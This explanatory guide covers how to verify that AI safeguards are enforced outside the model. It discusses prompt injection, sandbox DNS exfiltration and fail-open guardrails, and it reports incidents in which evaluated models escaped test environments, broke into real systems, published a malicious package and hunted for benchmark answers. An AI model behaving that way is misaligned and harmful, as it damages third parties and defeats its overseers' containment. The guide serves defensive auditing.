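# How to verify that an AI safeguard is enforced outside the model

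## Safeguards inside the model and safeguards outside it

An AI safeguard is a measure that keeps an AI product from producing certain outputs or taking certain actions, such as giving instructions for a weapon, reading another customer's files or refunding more than an order cost. Some safeguards are part of the AI model, the trained network that reads and generates text. Developers train the model to refuse, or they write the limit into its instructions. Other safeguards are separate software or hardware that allows or blocks requests or actions.

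A *behavioral safeguard* is a limit that holds only because the model's training or prompt leads it to comply. An *architectural safeguard* is a limit enforced by something other than the model, so it holds whatever the model outputs. The *enforcement layer* is the component that enforces an architectural safeguard by allowing or blocking an input, an output or an action.

Vendors often describe a safeguard as "hard", meaning that separate code enforces it and clever wording can't bypass it. Some of these guarantees have proved overstated. Buyers, auditors and regulators usually see only the product's interface, where a refusal can look the same whichever component produced it. To check a vendor's claim, they first need to know where in a product a safeguard can sit.

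### The path of a request

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, by Google employees Saboo and Dong (2026), describes a customer-support agent that handles returns. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task.

When a customer writes that an order arrived damaged, the product's server assembles the text that the model will read. This text begins with the *system prompt*, which holds the developer's standing instructions, followed by the customer's message and anything else the product supplies, such as a note from an earlier conversation or the result of a database lookup. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it works with. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains that a language model has no built-in separation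 between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token. A line that an attacker hides in a web page can therefore steer the model much as the developer's own instructions do, which security researchers call prompt injection.

A *guardrail* is a component that screens inputs, outputs or tool calls. It may examine text before the model reads it or while the model is working. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library describes one stage that runs before the model call, one that runs in parallel with it and one that runs on the finished output, plus a further check on tool calls.

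The model then generates a reply or a *tool call*, a structured request for software to act, such as by running a calculation or writing a refund to the ledger. The model cannot carry out the request itself. A program around it, the harness, does that, and an enforcement layer can intervene before the harness carries out the request. If the tool call runs code, the code should run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with restricted files, memory and network access. Saboo and Dong's sandbox has no network connection and stops any script after five seconds. If the call goes to an outside service, it needs a *credential*, a password or token that the service accepts.

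Where a credential is stored can matter more than anything the model has learned. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which code generated by Anthropic's model Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose them. Issuing tokens with narrower permissions would have relied on a guess about what Claude could not do with them, and that guess gets worse as models improve. The engineers instead moved the tokens out of Claude's reach. For many tools, Claude now sends its call to a proxy, which fetches the credential from a vault and contacts the outside service.

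The common safeguards fall on this path as follows.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | In the text the model reads | The model following an instruction when other text pulls against it |
| Fine-tuning (further training on examples of wanted behavior) | In the model's weights | The training carrying over to the case at hand |
| Trained classifier | Beside the model, on inputs or outputs | The classifier recognizing the case, and running on that route |
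| Fixed rule engine | Between the model and its tools | A correct and complete rule, and no way around the engine |
| Sandbox | Around the code the agent runs | Sound isolation software and tight settings |
| Withheld credential | In a vault or proxy outside the sandbox | No copy within the agent's reach, and a proxy that limits what it will do on request |

The first two are behavioral. The other four sit outside the model, though they have less in common than that suggests.

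### Outside the model does not mean rule-based

Whether a safeguard sits outside the model is a separate question from whether it decides by a fixed rule or a learned judgment, but people who write about guardrails often confuse the two. *AI Guardrails Demystified*, from the security newsletter appsecthings, separates "architectural" guardrails from "model" guardrails and puts external classifiers in the second group, with fine-tuning and system prompts. This is defensible as a grouping by reliability, since all of them rest on learned behavior, but it obscures the fact that a separate classifier can stop a harmful reply even after an attacker has completely jailbroken the main model. A vendor can also exploit the confusion by calling a classifier architectural and letting the customer assume that it is certain to work.

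Microsoft runs a filter of this kind for models on its Azure cloud, using several trained classifiers to check both the prompt and the model's reply. It trained and tested the classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others. Changing the language may therefore be enough to weaken the filter, even though it is outside the model.

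Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, give the idea a mathematical form. The authors work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails. They treat a guardrail as a separate function applied to the model's output, with a decision π that equals 1 if the output passes and 0 if it does not. Two error rates then describe it: the probability that π = 1 when the output is harmful, and the probability that π = 0 when the output is safe. Their hypothesis is that pushing the first rate down costs usefulness or raises the second. It follows from the definitions that

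P(harm reaches the user) = P(model outputs harm) × P(π = 1 | output is harmful).

An external classifier lets through only a fraction of the model's failures. The size of that fraction depends on the attacker, who will look for wording that gets past both the model's own safeguards and the classifier. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) cites earlier attacks that evaded commercial filters up to 100% of the time by inserting odd characters into the text. An external classifier can therefore block everything it flags, whatever the model outputs, but it can still miss harmful text.

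Fixed rules also make mistakes, but more repeatably. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Saboo and Dong's demonstration code has a different fault. Its gateway is meant to limit refunds to the $149 order total, so it blocks any database update to the orders table that lacks the characters "149.00". A refund of 9149.00 contains those characters, so the gateway will allow it every time, whichever model wrote the request, until someone finds the fault by reading the code or testing that amount.

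One design is partly inside the model and partly outside it. Khatri and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the internal activations of Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The probe is separate code, and the model's text cannot overrule its decision. But its input comes from inside the model, so a vendor who calls such a probe "independent of the model" is only partly right. They have not shown that a probe trained on one model works on another, and on two of their three test sets the probe missed about 19% of the harmful items.

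### The reference monitor

Computer security has a much older standard for judging an enforcement layer. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them would write programs to attack it. An expert panel, whose report its member James Anderson wrote, proposed the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set three conditions:

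1. Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
2. The system always invokes it.
3. It is small enough for analysis and tests that are demonstrably complete.

Anderson justified the third condition by arguing that a system can't be certified unless someone can establish that the mechanism works correctly in all cases. The report applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but that check was mostly off whenever the operating system did a job on a program's behalf, so the second condition failed. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would have failed the third condition, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to check completely.

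Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, named the second condition *complete mediation*, a term still used today. It requires every access to every object to pass a check for authority, including during startup, crash recovery and maintenance, which designers tend to forget. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, since the permission may have changed.

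A system prompt fails all three conditions, because an attacker's text can change its effect, nothing invokes it as a separate check, and nobody can test a large model exhaustively. A classifier in its own process can meet the first two if the product sends every input and output through it, but it fails the third because it can't be tested exhaustively either. A withheld credential comes closest to meeting all three, because the agent cannot alter a key it does not hold, the outside service requires the key on each request, and only a vault and a proxy are left to inspect.

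Recent agent designs aim to meet all the conditions. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a monitor that runs as a separate process between the model's client and the tool server. Each tool call passes through four layers of deterministic policy, any of which can block it. Mediation is complete because, in the deployment the paper describes, the monitor is the only connection to the tools. If a customer adds a second connection, mediation is no longer complete, even though the monitor's code hasn't changed. *Agenra* (2026) goes furthest on the third condition. Its core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs about the program. The proofs cover whether the core applies its policy correctly, but they don't help if the policy lacks a rule or if a compromised address book gives the monitor a wrong address to approve.

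Vendors document gaps in mediation in their own commercial products. API7, which makes a gateway for AI traffic, states that its guardrails do not run on file upload and retrieval routes, whatever the customer's settings. Microsoft's content filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper. A customer who tested only the chat window would not find either gap.

Enforcement layers also break, time out or lose their connection. A layer that *fails closed* then blocks the action, and one that *fails open* lets it through. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "fail-safe defaults" is that systems should start from no access and grant permission explicitly. A mistake in such a system usually causes a refusal, and users complain. A mistake in a system that lists what to forbid tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI's Guardrails library uses "fail-safe" to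 mean the opposite. In its "fail-safe" mode, which is the default, a guardrail that cannot run reports no violation and the request continues. Developers have to turn on a stricter mode to get an error instead. Arcjet, another guardrail vendor, warns that its direct check fails open, so an "allow" does not prove the rules ran. Its tool adapters deny by default.

### How the two kinds fail

The measured failure rate of a behavioral safeguard depends heavily on the attack wording, the system prompt and the definition of failure, so a vendor who quotes a single rate has chosen all three. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, gave models a file-deletion tool and planted a false instruction in the agent's stored memory. With a single attack wording that named the protected folder, vulnerable models issued the delete call in 40% to 100% of trials, and the rates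 for particular models shifted between test periods. With 50 varied wordings across 29 model endpoints, the average failure rate was 1.21% under the scoring rule that Leong had fixed in advance. For the same trials, the rate was 12.9% under a broader rule that also counted attempts to delete the parent folder, and 20.2% when every delete call counted. The failures largely disappeared when the system prompt explicitly forbade deletion.

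A model's good behavior can also make it hard to notice that an external safeguard is missing. In the tests for *Parallax* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request, whatever safeguards surrounded them, which made rules in the prompt look effective. The researchers then assumed that an attacker had taken over the model, so they sent the harmful actions straight to the external boundary, which blocked 98.9% of them in its default setting and all of them in its strictest. Prompt rules give no protection in that situation because they exist only inside the compromised model.

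Leong also tested an external monitor. In 1,350 sandbox trials, it rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and no file outside the permitted scope was deleted. The attempts included 34 that used symbolic links (files that point to another location), which a simple comparison of folder names would have let through. Leong rightly presents this as a test of whether the code works as designed, not as an estimate of resistance to a determined attacker. A separate set of 473 attacks found one bug, which has since been patched. When an agent held a valid permission, deletions within its scope went ahead in 31 of 42 trials because the monitor could not detect that they were unwanted.

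That last result shows the limit of the architectural approach, and researchers disagree about how much it matters. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that training can lower attack rates but cannot provide guarantees, so external enforcement is a precondition for using agents in high-stakes science. *Kairos* (2026) describes a difficulty with external enforcement. Whether an action is legitimate often depends on where a piece of data came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which it cannot specify in advance. The monitor therefore has to err towards blocking honest work or letting attacks through. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a study of a simulated society of agents, concludes that fixed rules work best at the point where agents interact, but leaves harms that depend on how a permitted action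 is interpreted to the model's training and to monitoring. This seems more accurate, since neither kind of safeguard is always safer. A refund cap stops a hijacked agent from paying out $10,000 but does nothing about a fraudulent claim for $100, which a well-trained model might catch.

A tester outside the company has to check behavioral and architectural limits differently. A behavioral limit fails at some rate, so the tester needs to run many trials with varied wording and repeat them when the vendor changes the model or the prompt. An architectural limit fails through bugs, loose settings and unguarded routes. A thousand blocked attempts on one route are little evidence that another route is guarded, and a single success refutes a claim that the limit always holds. The vendor can also break an architectural limit by changing one setting, without visibly changing how the model answers.

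## Security guarantees that turned out to be overstated

When a vendor misdescribes a safeguard or accidentally breaks one, the product usually keeps working, so customers have no reason to check the safeguard. In 2025 or 2026, AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI each relied on a claim of isolation that proved wrong, though in different ways. Zoom had earlier made comparable claims about encryption, Evolv about weapon detection, and Volkswagen about car emissions.

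### AWS's sandbox for agent code

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents. Its Code Interpreter runs code that an agent has written, for instance to total the columns of a spreadsheet. Customers choose one of three network settings for this code: public, VPC or sandbox. Public mode gives the code full internet access, and VPC mode connects it to a private network that the customer configures. AWS advertised sandbox mode, the simple option for cutting off network access, as "complete isolation with no external access".

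Sandbox mode blocked direct connections to outside machines, but code running in it could still look up domain names. In a lookup, a computer queries the Domain Name System (DNS) for the numerical address behind a name such as example.com. The query reaches a server controlled by the name's owner, who can read it and choose the answer. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust used these lookups to send commands into their own sandbox and take files out, as described in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026). The environment still reported that network access was off, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*.

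An attacker would first have to get code into the interpreter, but a prompt injection hidden in an uploaded file can do that. The advertised guarantee also increased the possible damage. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that customers who trusted the sandbox often gave its code powerful permissions they would never have given to code with internet access. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read every storage bucket and every stored secret in a customer's account.

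Both teams found the gap without AWS's source code. BeyondTrust's researchers ran a DNS lookup from inside the sandbox and saw it arrive at a server they controlled. Unit 42 noticed that the sandbox had to send logs to S3, AWS's storage service, and reasoned that it must be able to look up names if it reached S3 by name. They then tried a name unrelated to AWS, and the lookup succeeded.

AWS took seven and a half months to close the channel. Most of the dates below come from BeyondTrust. Unit 42 gives the date of its own report, and Gebala's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* gives the date of the general release.

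| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the gap to AWS |
| September 4 | AWS reproduces it |
| October 13 | AWS moves AgentCore from preview to general release |
| November 1 | AWS deploys a fix |
| November 17 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has rolled the fix back; Unit 42 reports the same gap |
| December 23 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it will change the documentation instead |
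| March 16, 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| April 15 | AWS closes the channel |

AWS cited only "other factors" for withdrawing the November fix. It rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card. It said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". According to AWS, sandbox mode allowed lookups because the code needed them to reach S3, and customers who wanted complete network isolation should use VPC mode.

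This defense has some merit, because BeyondTrust reports that customers had wanted S3 access from the sandbox, which gave AWS a reason to leave lookups on. But a sandbox built to reach S3 has external access, so the original claim of "no external access" was wrong even if nobody could misuse the lookups. AWS had also deployed a fix before it decided that the behavior was intended, which suggests that its engineers had read the claim much as the researchers did. AWS's *Resource management* page now describes sandbox mode as giving "limited external network access to AWS services". The lasting fix did not come until 30 days after publication.

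On April 26, 2026, the cloud engineer Mariusz Gebala tested all three modes. In sandbox mode, external domain names no longer resolved, and of the addresses Gebala tried, only S3 accepted a connection. In VPC mode, which AWS had recommended for complete isolation, external names still resolved even though the private network had no route to the internet. They stopped resolving once Gebala added AWS's separate DNS firewall. Gebala did not move data out this way, so the test shows only that the path was open. AWS had mentioned in its statement that VPC mode gives customers control over DNS lookups, and its advice to Unit 42 included the firewall. But a customer who only switched to VPC mode, as the statement seemed to advise, would still have had incomplete isolation.

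### Anthropic's offline tests

The company Irregular tests how well AI models can hack, usually before release. Its exercises for Anthropic included "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that the environment was a simulation and that it had no internet access.

Anthropic relied on this guarantee as a buyer relies on a vendor's assurance, though it was not a marketing claim. It ran the tests without the classifiers that normally screen Claude's inputs and outputs, to measure what the underlying model could do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment contains the model.

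The machines in fact had live internet access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the access was unintentional. Three incidents followed, in six runs:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target and found a real company whose web address matched the name that Irregular had invented. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data.
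- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

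Nobody noticed the three incidents at the time. Anthropic began to look on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed an escape of its own. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and had identified all three incidents, the earliest from April, by the next day. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had contacted by the time it published, on July 30, had detected anything.

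The review was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a batch that its search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, the earliest known, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model had accidentally disabled its own target and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the setup prevented it. It then reached a real organization's system and gained administrator-level access. In September, Anthropic reported that it had since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

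Watching the model's behavior was a poor way to find this fault. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and that logs of hacking exercises are full of suspicious activity anyway. At a rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, a reviewer who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing an incident. Trying once to open an outside web page from the test machine before the first run would probably have exposed the open connection.

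Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. A month later, it admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that containment had depended mostly on one safeguard, the way the test environment was set up. It has since added a classifier that blocks apparent escape attempts before a tool call runs, and it now asks its testing partners to verify the sandbox before each evaluation. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. The supplier's mistake also affected two other laboratories. Semafor reported in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that models from Meta and OpenAI had compromised outside organizations during Irregular's tests, and that Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tests.

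Anthropic also had to correct its account of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model behaved much as before until the evidence was unambiguous. An auditor should therefore treat a vendor's first incident report as provisional, particularly its explanation of why a model acted as it did. Anthropic did not change its view of the missing control, and still believes that none of this would have happened if the machines had been offline.

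### OpenAI's isolated environment

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review had a different cause. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to lumping the summer's cases together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected theirs to the internet, and the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access for a test in which agents then took unauthorized actions. Martin complains that nobody was monitoring any of these tests.

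OpenAI (2026) described its benchmarks as running in a "highly isolated environment". The environment did block direct internet access, and the models could reach only an internal server that fetched software packages from public registries for them. But this server, a third-party product called Artifactory, had a flaw unknown to its maker. The models found the flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test.

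Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it on July 16, 2026, before it knew whose agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI on July 19 led its staff to the same activity. They connected it to the intrusion on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to May 26, during a training run, and says that one internal team saw instances of it in late May. The people who handled an outage of the package server in early July did not know how significant this access was. They had rebuilt the server by July 8, and agents regained internet access the same day. Public disclosure came eight weeks after the first escape, in the July 21 post that contains OpenAI's phrase "highly isolated." The phrase fairly described the design, but the running system had not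 matched it since May.

OpenAI stopped the evaluation runs, reported the flaw to the software's maker and tightened its network settings, accepting that this would slow its research. It published a technical report in August. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behavior the same day.

Trying to open an outside web page would have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environment, but not the flaw in OpenAI's sandbox. The attempt would have failed there, and a tester might have concluded that the isolation was sound. Only someone who attacked the package server itself could have found the flaw. OpenAI had made that server part of the enforcement layer by giving it the sandbox's only outside connection, but a general-purpose package server is far too large to meet Anderson's third condition for a reference monitor, that it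 be small enough to test completely.

### Zoom's encryption

From at least 2016, the videoconferencing company Zoom told customers that it secured their calls with "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption". End-to-end encryption means that only the people in a conversation have the keys to read it, so the company that carries the traffic cannot. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business claims, said Zoom provided a lower level of security. Its main point, according to ITPro's *FTC finalizes settlement with Zoom*, was that Zoom kept the keys itself. The FTC also alleged that some meeting data had sat unencrypted on Zoom's servers for up to 60 days.

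Zoom had claimed for at least four years that its video meetings were end-to-end encrypted. Nobody on a call could have noticed that they weren't, since a call sounds the same whoever holds the keys. The news site The Intercept exposed the false claim in March 2020 by asking Zoom directly whether the meetings were end-to-end encrypted. Zoom said they were not, and explained that it used "end" to mean a point that could be one of its own servers. The FTC was already investigating the company. IAPP's *FTC orders Zoom to tighten data security practices* reports that the inquiry began more than a year before the November 2020 settlement and became a priority that spring, when Zoom's user numbers had jumped from 10 million to 300 million in about four months.

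Zoom introduced real end-to-end encryption for all users in October 2020 (Shanahan, *Zoom settles with FTC over claims it misled users on encryption strength*, 2020) and settled with the FTC the following month. The settlement required the company to set up a security program, stop misrepresenting its protections and accept an independent assessment every two years (Morris, *Zoom settles FTC case accusing it of privacy missteps with no fine*, 2020). The commissioners approved these terms by 3 votes to 2 (Axios, *Zoom promises security improvements to end federal investigation*, 2020). Zoom said that it had already fixed the problems, and the FTC had not alleged that hackers exploited them (Fortune, 2020). Customers were still harmed, because they had trusted Zoom with conversations they might otherwise have held elsewhere.

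### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use sensors and AI to find weapons at the entrances of schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that Evolv had deceptively advertised that the scanners "would detect all weapons" and ignore harmless belongings. Evolv also claimed that the scanners would cut staffing costs by 70%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*.

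Evolv had claimed that its scanners had a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm rate close to zero. But Government Technology quotes the FTC's finding that they had missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. One of the missed weapons was a seven-inch knife that an attacker used in a school stabbing in 2022.

A single missed knife is enough to disprove Evolv's claim to detect "all weapons", yet the claim stood for about two years after the stabbing. StateScoop's *AI weapon-detection firm ‘deceptively’ advertised to schools, venues, says FTC* dates the start of the FTC's investigation to October 2023. During the investigation, Baltimore's school system signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract with Evolv.

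Under its settlement, Evolv had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, and it may no longer make false claims about detection, false alarms, comparisons with metal detectors or its use of AI. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes the first charge as one of "false and unsubstantiated claims". The word "unsubstantiated" matters to anyone who buys a safeguard, because a vendor who has never measured how often its product misses has no basis for claiming complete detection, even if no customer has found a failure yet.

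### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen sold its diesel cars in the United States as "clean diesel", with government certificates stating that they met legal pollution limits. The certificates were based on laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed driving pattern. The cars' software detected these tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emission controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

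Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A BMW mostly stayed within emissions limits, but two Volkswagens exceeded them by 5 to 35 times, although the same cars had passed in a laboratory.

The group published these results in May 2014, when affected cars had been on sale for more than five years. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but regulators found that the update made little difference on the road. They refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models, and in September 2015 the company admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced the violations that month. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. Volkswagen agreed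 in 2016 to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle the main American claims, much of it for buying cars back, and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

The university researchers succeeded because they measured the cars under conditions that the software did not recognize as a test. More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the cars would have passed them all.

### Four kinds of failure

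The six cases fall into four types, with AWS's sandbox belonging to two.

| Failure | Cases | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A word that meant less than readers took it to mean | Zoom's "end-to-end"; AWS's "complete isolation" | A journalist's direct question; researchers' lookups |
| A description with no control behind it | "No internet access" in Anthropic's prompt | A search of old transcripts, prompted by another company's incident |
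| A real control with a gap | OpenAI's package server; Evolv's scanners; AWS's sandbox | A victim's security team; a stabbing; researchers' lookups |
| Different behavior under test | Volkswagen's emissions software | Measurements on the road |

AWS's case appears twice because AWS and the researchers never agreed on what had gone wrong. Either AWS meant to allow lookups and its documentation was wrong, or it meant what it had documented and its sandbox had a gap. Customers' data was exposed either way. Changing the documentation protects future customers who read it, but not those who have already given the sandbox access to their secrets.

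A safeguard that is described but doesn't exist may be the easiest failure to detect, if someone tries the forbidden action instead of asking about it or watching for it. Gaps in real controls are harder to find because a tester has to guess where they are. A check may run every time and still examine the wrong thing, as with the CoreBreak flaws in agent software that Forkast describes.

Volkswagen is the only one of the six known to have built its product to recognize a test. An AI vendor could do the same with far less engineering, because it can identify the account behind each request and could apply stricter filters to an auditor's account. An audit could also mislead without any intent to deceive, if the vendor gives the auditor a demonstration account with every guardrail on while paying customers have some turned off.

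## Turning a vendor's claim into statements that can be tested

A sentence in a sales brochure often makes several claims, some of which may be true and others false, so a tester should separate them before testing. The example from here on is a fictional AI purchasing agent that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them from a company's bank account. Its vendor says that the agent "cannot" pay more than $10,000 to an unapproved payee, because the limit is enforced outside the model.

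Suppose the product's model reads an invoice and issues a tool call with three fields: the payee's account number, the payee's category ("approved" or "unapproved") and the amount. A gateway checks the call against a fixed rule. If the rule allows the call, a payment service that holds the bank credential sends the money.

Real products come close to this. AWS, whose claim of "complete isolation" for AgentCore's sandbox proved wrong, also sells a gateway for agents' tool calls. A sample rule from AWS lets certain users "transfer funds when the amount is less than $10,000".

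### The purchasing agent's claim in eight statements

A version of the vendor's sentence that is precise enough to test might read as follows.

| Question | Statement for the vendor to confirm |
|---|---|
| Which action is blocked? | Any transfer that takes the 30-day total for one unapproved account above $10,000 |
| At which point? | After the model issues the call and before the bank receives the order |
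| By which component? | The gateway's rule engine, which contains no trained model |
| On what data? | The account number on the payment order, and a list of approved accounts that the agent cannot edit |
| Against which adversary? | Anyone who controls the text the model reads, or even everything the model outputs |
| On which routes and tiers? | Every credential that can move money from the account, on every plan the vendor sells |
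| What happens on failure? | No payment if the gateway is down, and no repeat payment if the bank's reply is lost |
| Who can change the rule? | Two named finance administrators, with a log of every change |

The original sentence leaves most of this open. "Pay more than $10,000" could mean one transfer or a running total. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, points out that payment rules check transactions one at a time, so repeated or split payments can each be valid but together exceed the intended limit. The vendor should also say whether the agent can add a payee to the approved list, since the agent could then get around the limit without violating it.

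The timing of the check matters because a payment takes several steps. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment. The payment provider doesn't reply in time, so the business pauses the agent. This stops new requests, but the hotel payment may already be in the provider's queue and go through minutes later. The rule can also be out of date when the gateway applies it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a procurement agent whose owner cuts its limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

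A statement about the adversary should specify which actions stay blocked rather than give a success rate, which depends on the model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a fixed-rule monitor around two small open models. The monitor let through 2 of 156 attacks with one model and 12 of 156 with the other. For both models, all the successful attacks belonged to the same task, in which the attacker only had to falsify content within an action that the policy permitted.

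Wording about routes needs close reading because a claim may cover only some of them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* promises "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent", but it also says that enforcement applies to tool traffic "routed through the Gateway". Both statements can be true, but mediation is complete only if the tools can't be reached any other way. In the payment example, a second bank credential in a recovery script would provide another route, as would a support employee who can send money by hand. Nandi and colleagues say the enforcement layer must cover both kinds of route.

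The vendor needs to describe what happens in two kinds of failure. If the gateway doesn't answer, the payment service should fail closed. If the bank receives the order but its reply is lost, a simple retry could pay the supplier twice. Nandi and colleagues' service avoids this by permanently recording that it is about to send a payment, so it cannot send the same one again after a crash.

Finally, somebody can usually switch the rule off. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting in which the gateway records what a rule would have blocked and blocks nothing. Developers can apply it to one rule or to the whole rule engine, and the engine's setting takes precedence. An auditor can easily miss this, because in AWS's sample listing a rule in log-only mode still has the status "ACTIVE", and its real mode appears in a separate field. The engine's mode is part of the gateway's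 configuration, so a tester needs to see both the rule's listing and that configuration.

An edit can also loosen a rule while appearing to tighten it. AWS gives the example of a discount rule that excludes limited-edition products. If someone narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200 units, an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. AWS supplies a tool that compares two versions of a rule and reports which requests the new one allows. A vendor could give the tool's output to an auditor after each change.

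### When the model writes what the rule reads

The statement about data is usually the hardest to pin down. The purchasing agent's gateway is fixed code outside the model, as the vendor says, but the model fills in the payee's category. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to label the sender "approved", and the model follows it, the gateway will apply its rule as written to a false input and allow a $25,000 payment. The limit therefore depends on the model categorizing payees correctly, so in practice it is a behavioral safeguard, even though the vendor can truthfully say that separate code enforces it.

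AWS's article contains an example of this mixture. Its sample rule gives a bulk discount to platinum customers who order at least 50 items, except for certain product types. The customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, but the order quantity and product types come from the model's tool call. AWS argues that the rule constrains these fields because the gateway will reject any value outside the permitted range. That is true, but a false value inside the range passes. If the tool call lists 50 items for an order of five, the customer gets the discount unless the discount tool checks the order itself.

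A tester can sort the fields by what happens to them after the check. The amount is fairly safe for the model to write because the payment service sends whatever amount the field contains. If the model enters $9,000 for a $25,000 invoice, only $9,000 leaves the account. The category is unsafe because only the rule uses it, so a false category changes the decision without changing the payment.

AWS's product makes such fields hard to avoid. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an ordinary rule can read the tool's input parameters and some facts about the signed-in user, but nothing else about the request. The rule therefore cannot look up a payee in the company's supplier database. A developer can write approved account numbers into the rule, or have the payment service look up the payee. If the developer adds a "category" parameter instead, the model will fill it in.

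Several designs take the decisive facts from somewhere else:

- *ROPE* (2026) labels each piece of text the agent reads with its origin, then checks whether sensitive values, such as a payee, came from a trusted one. No model runs during this check, although a model that sees only trusted input helps to set the policy for each task.
- In Nandi and colleagues' service, the agent can only ask for a payment that the service has already approved, so the agent's request carries no authority of its own.
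- The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases by agents, uses a signed mandate that fixes the payee and the amount, as *ActWithin* (2026) explains.

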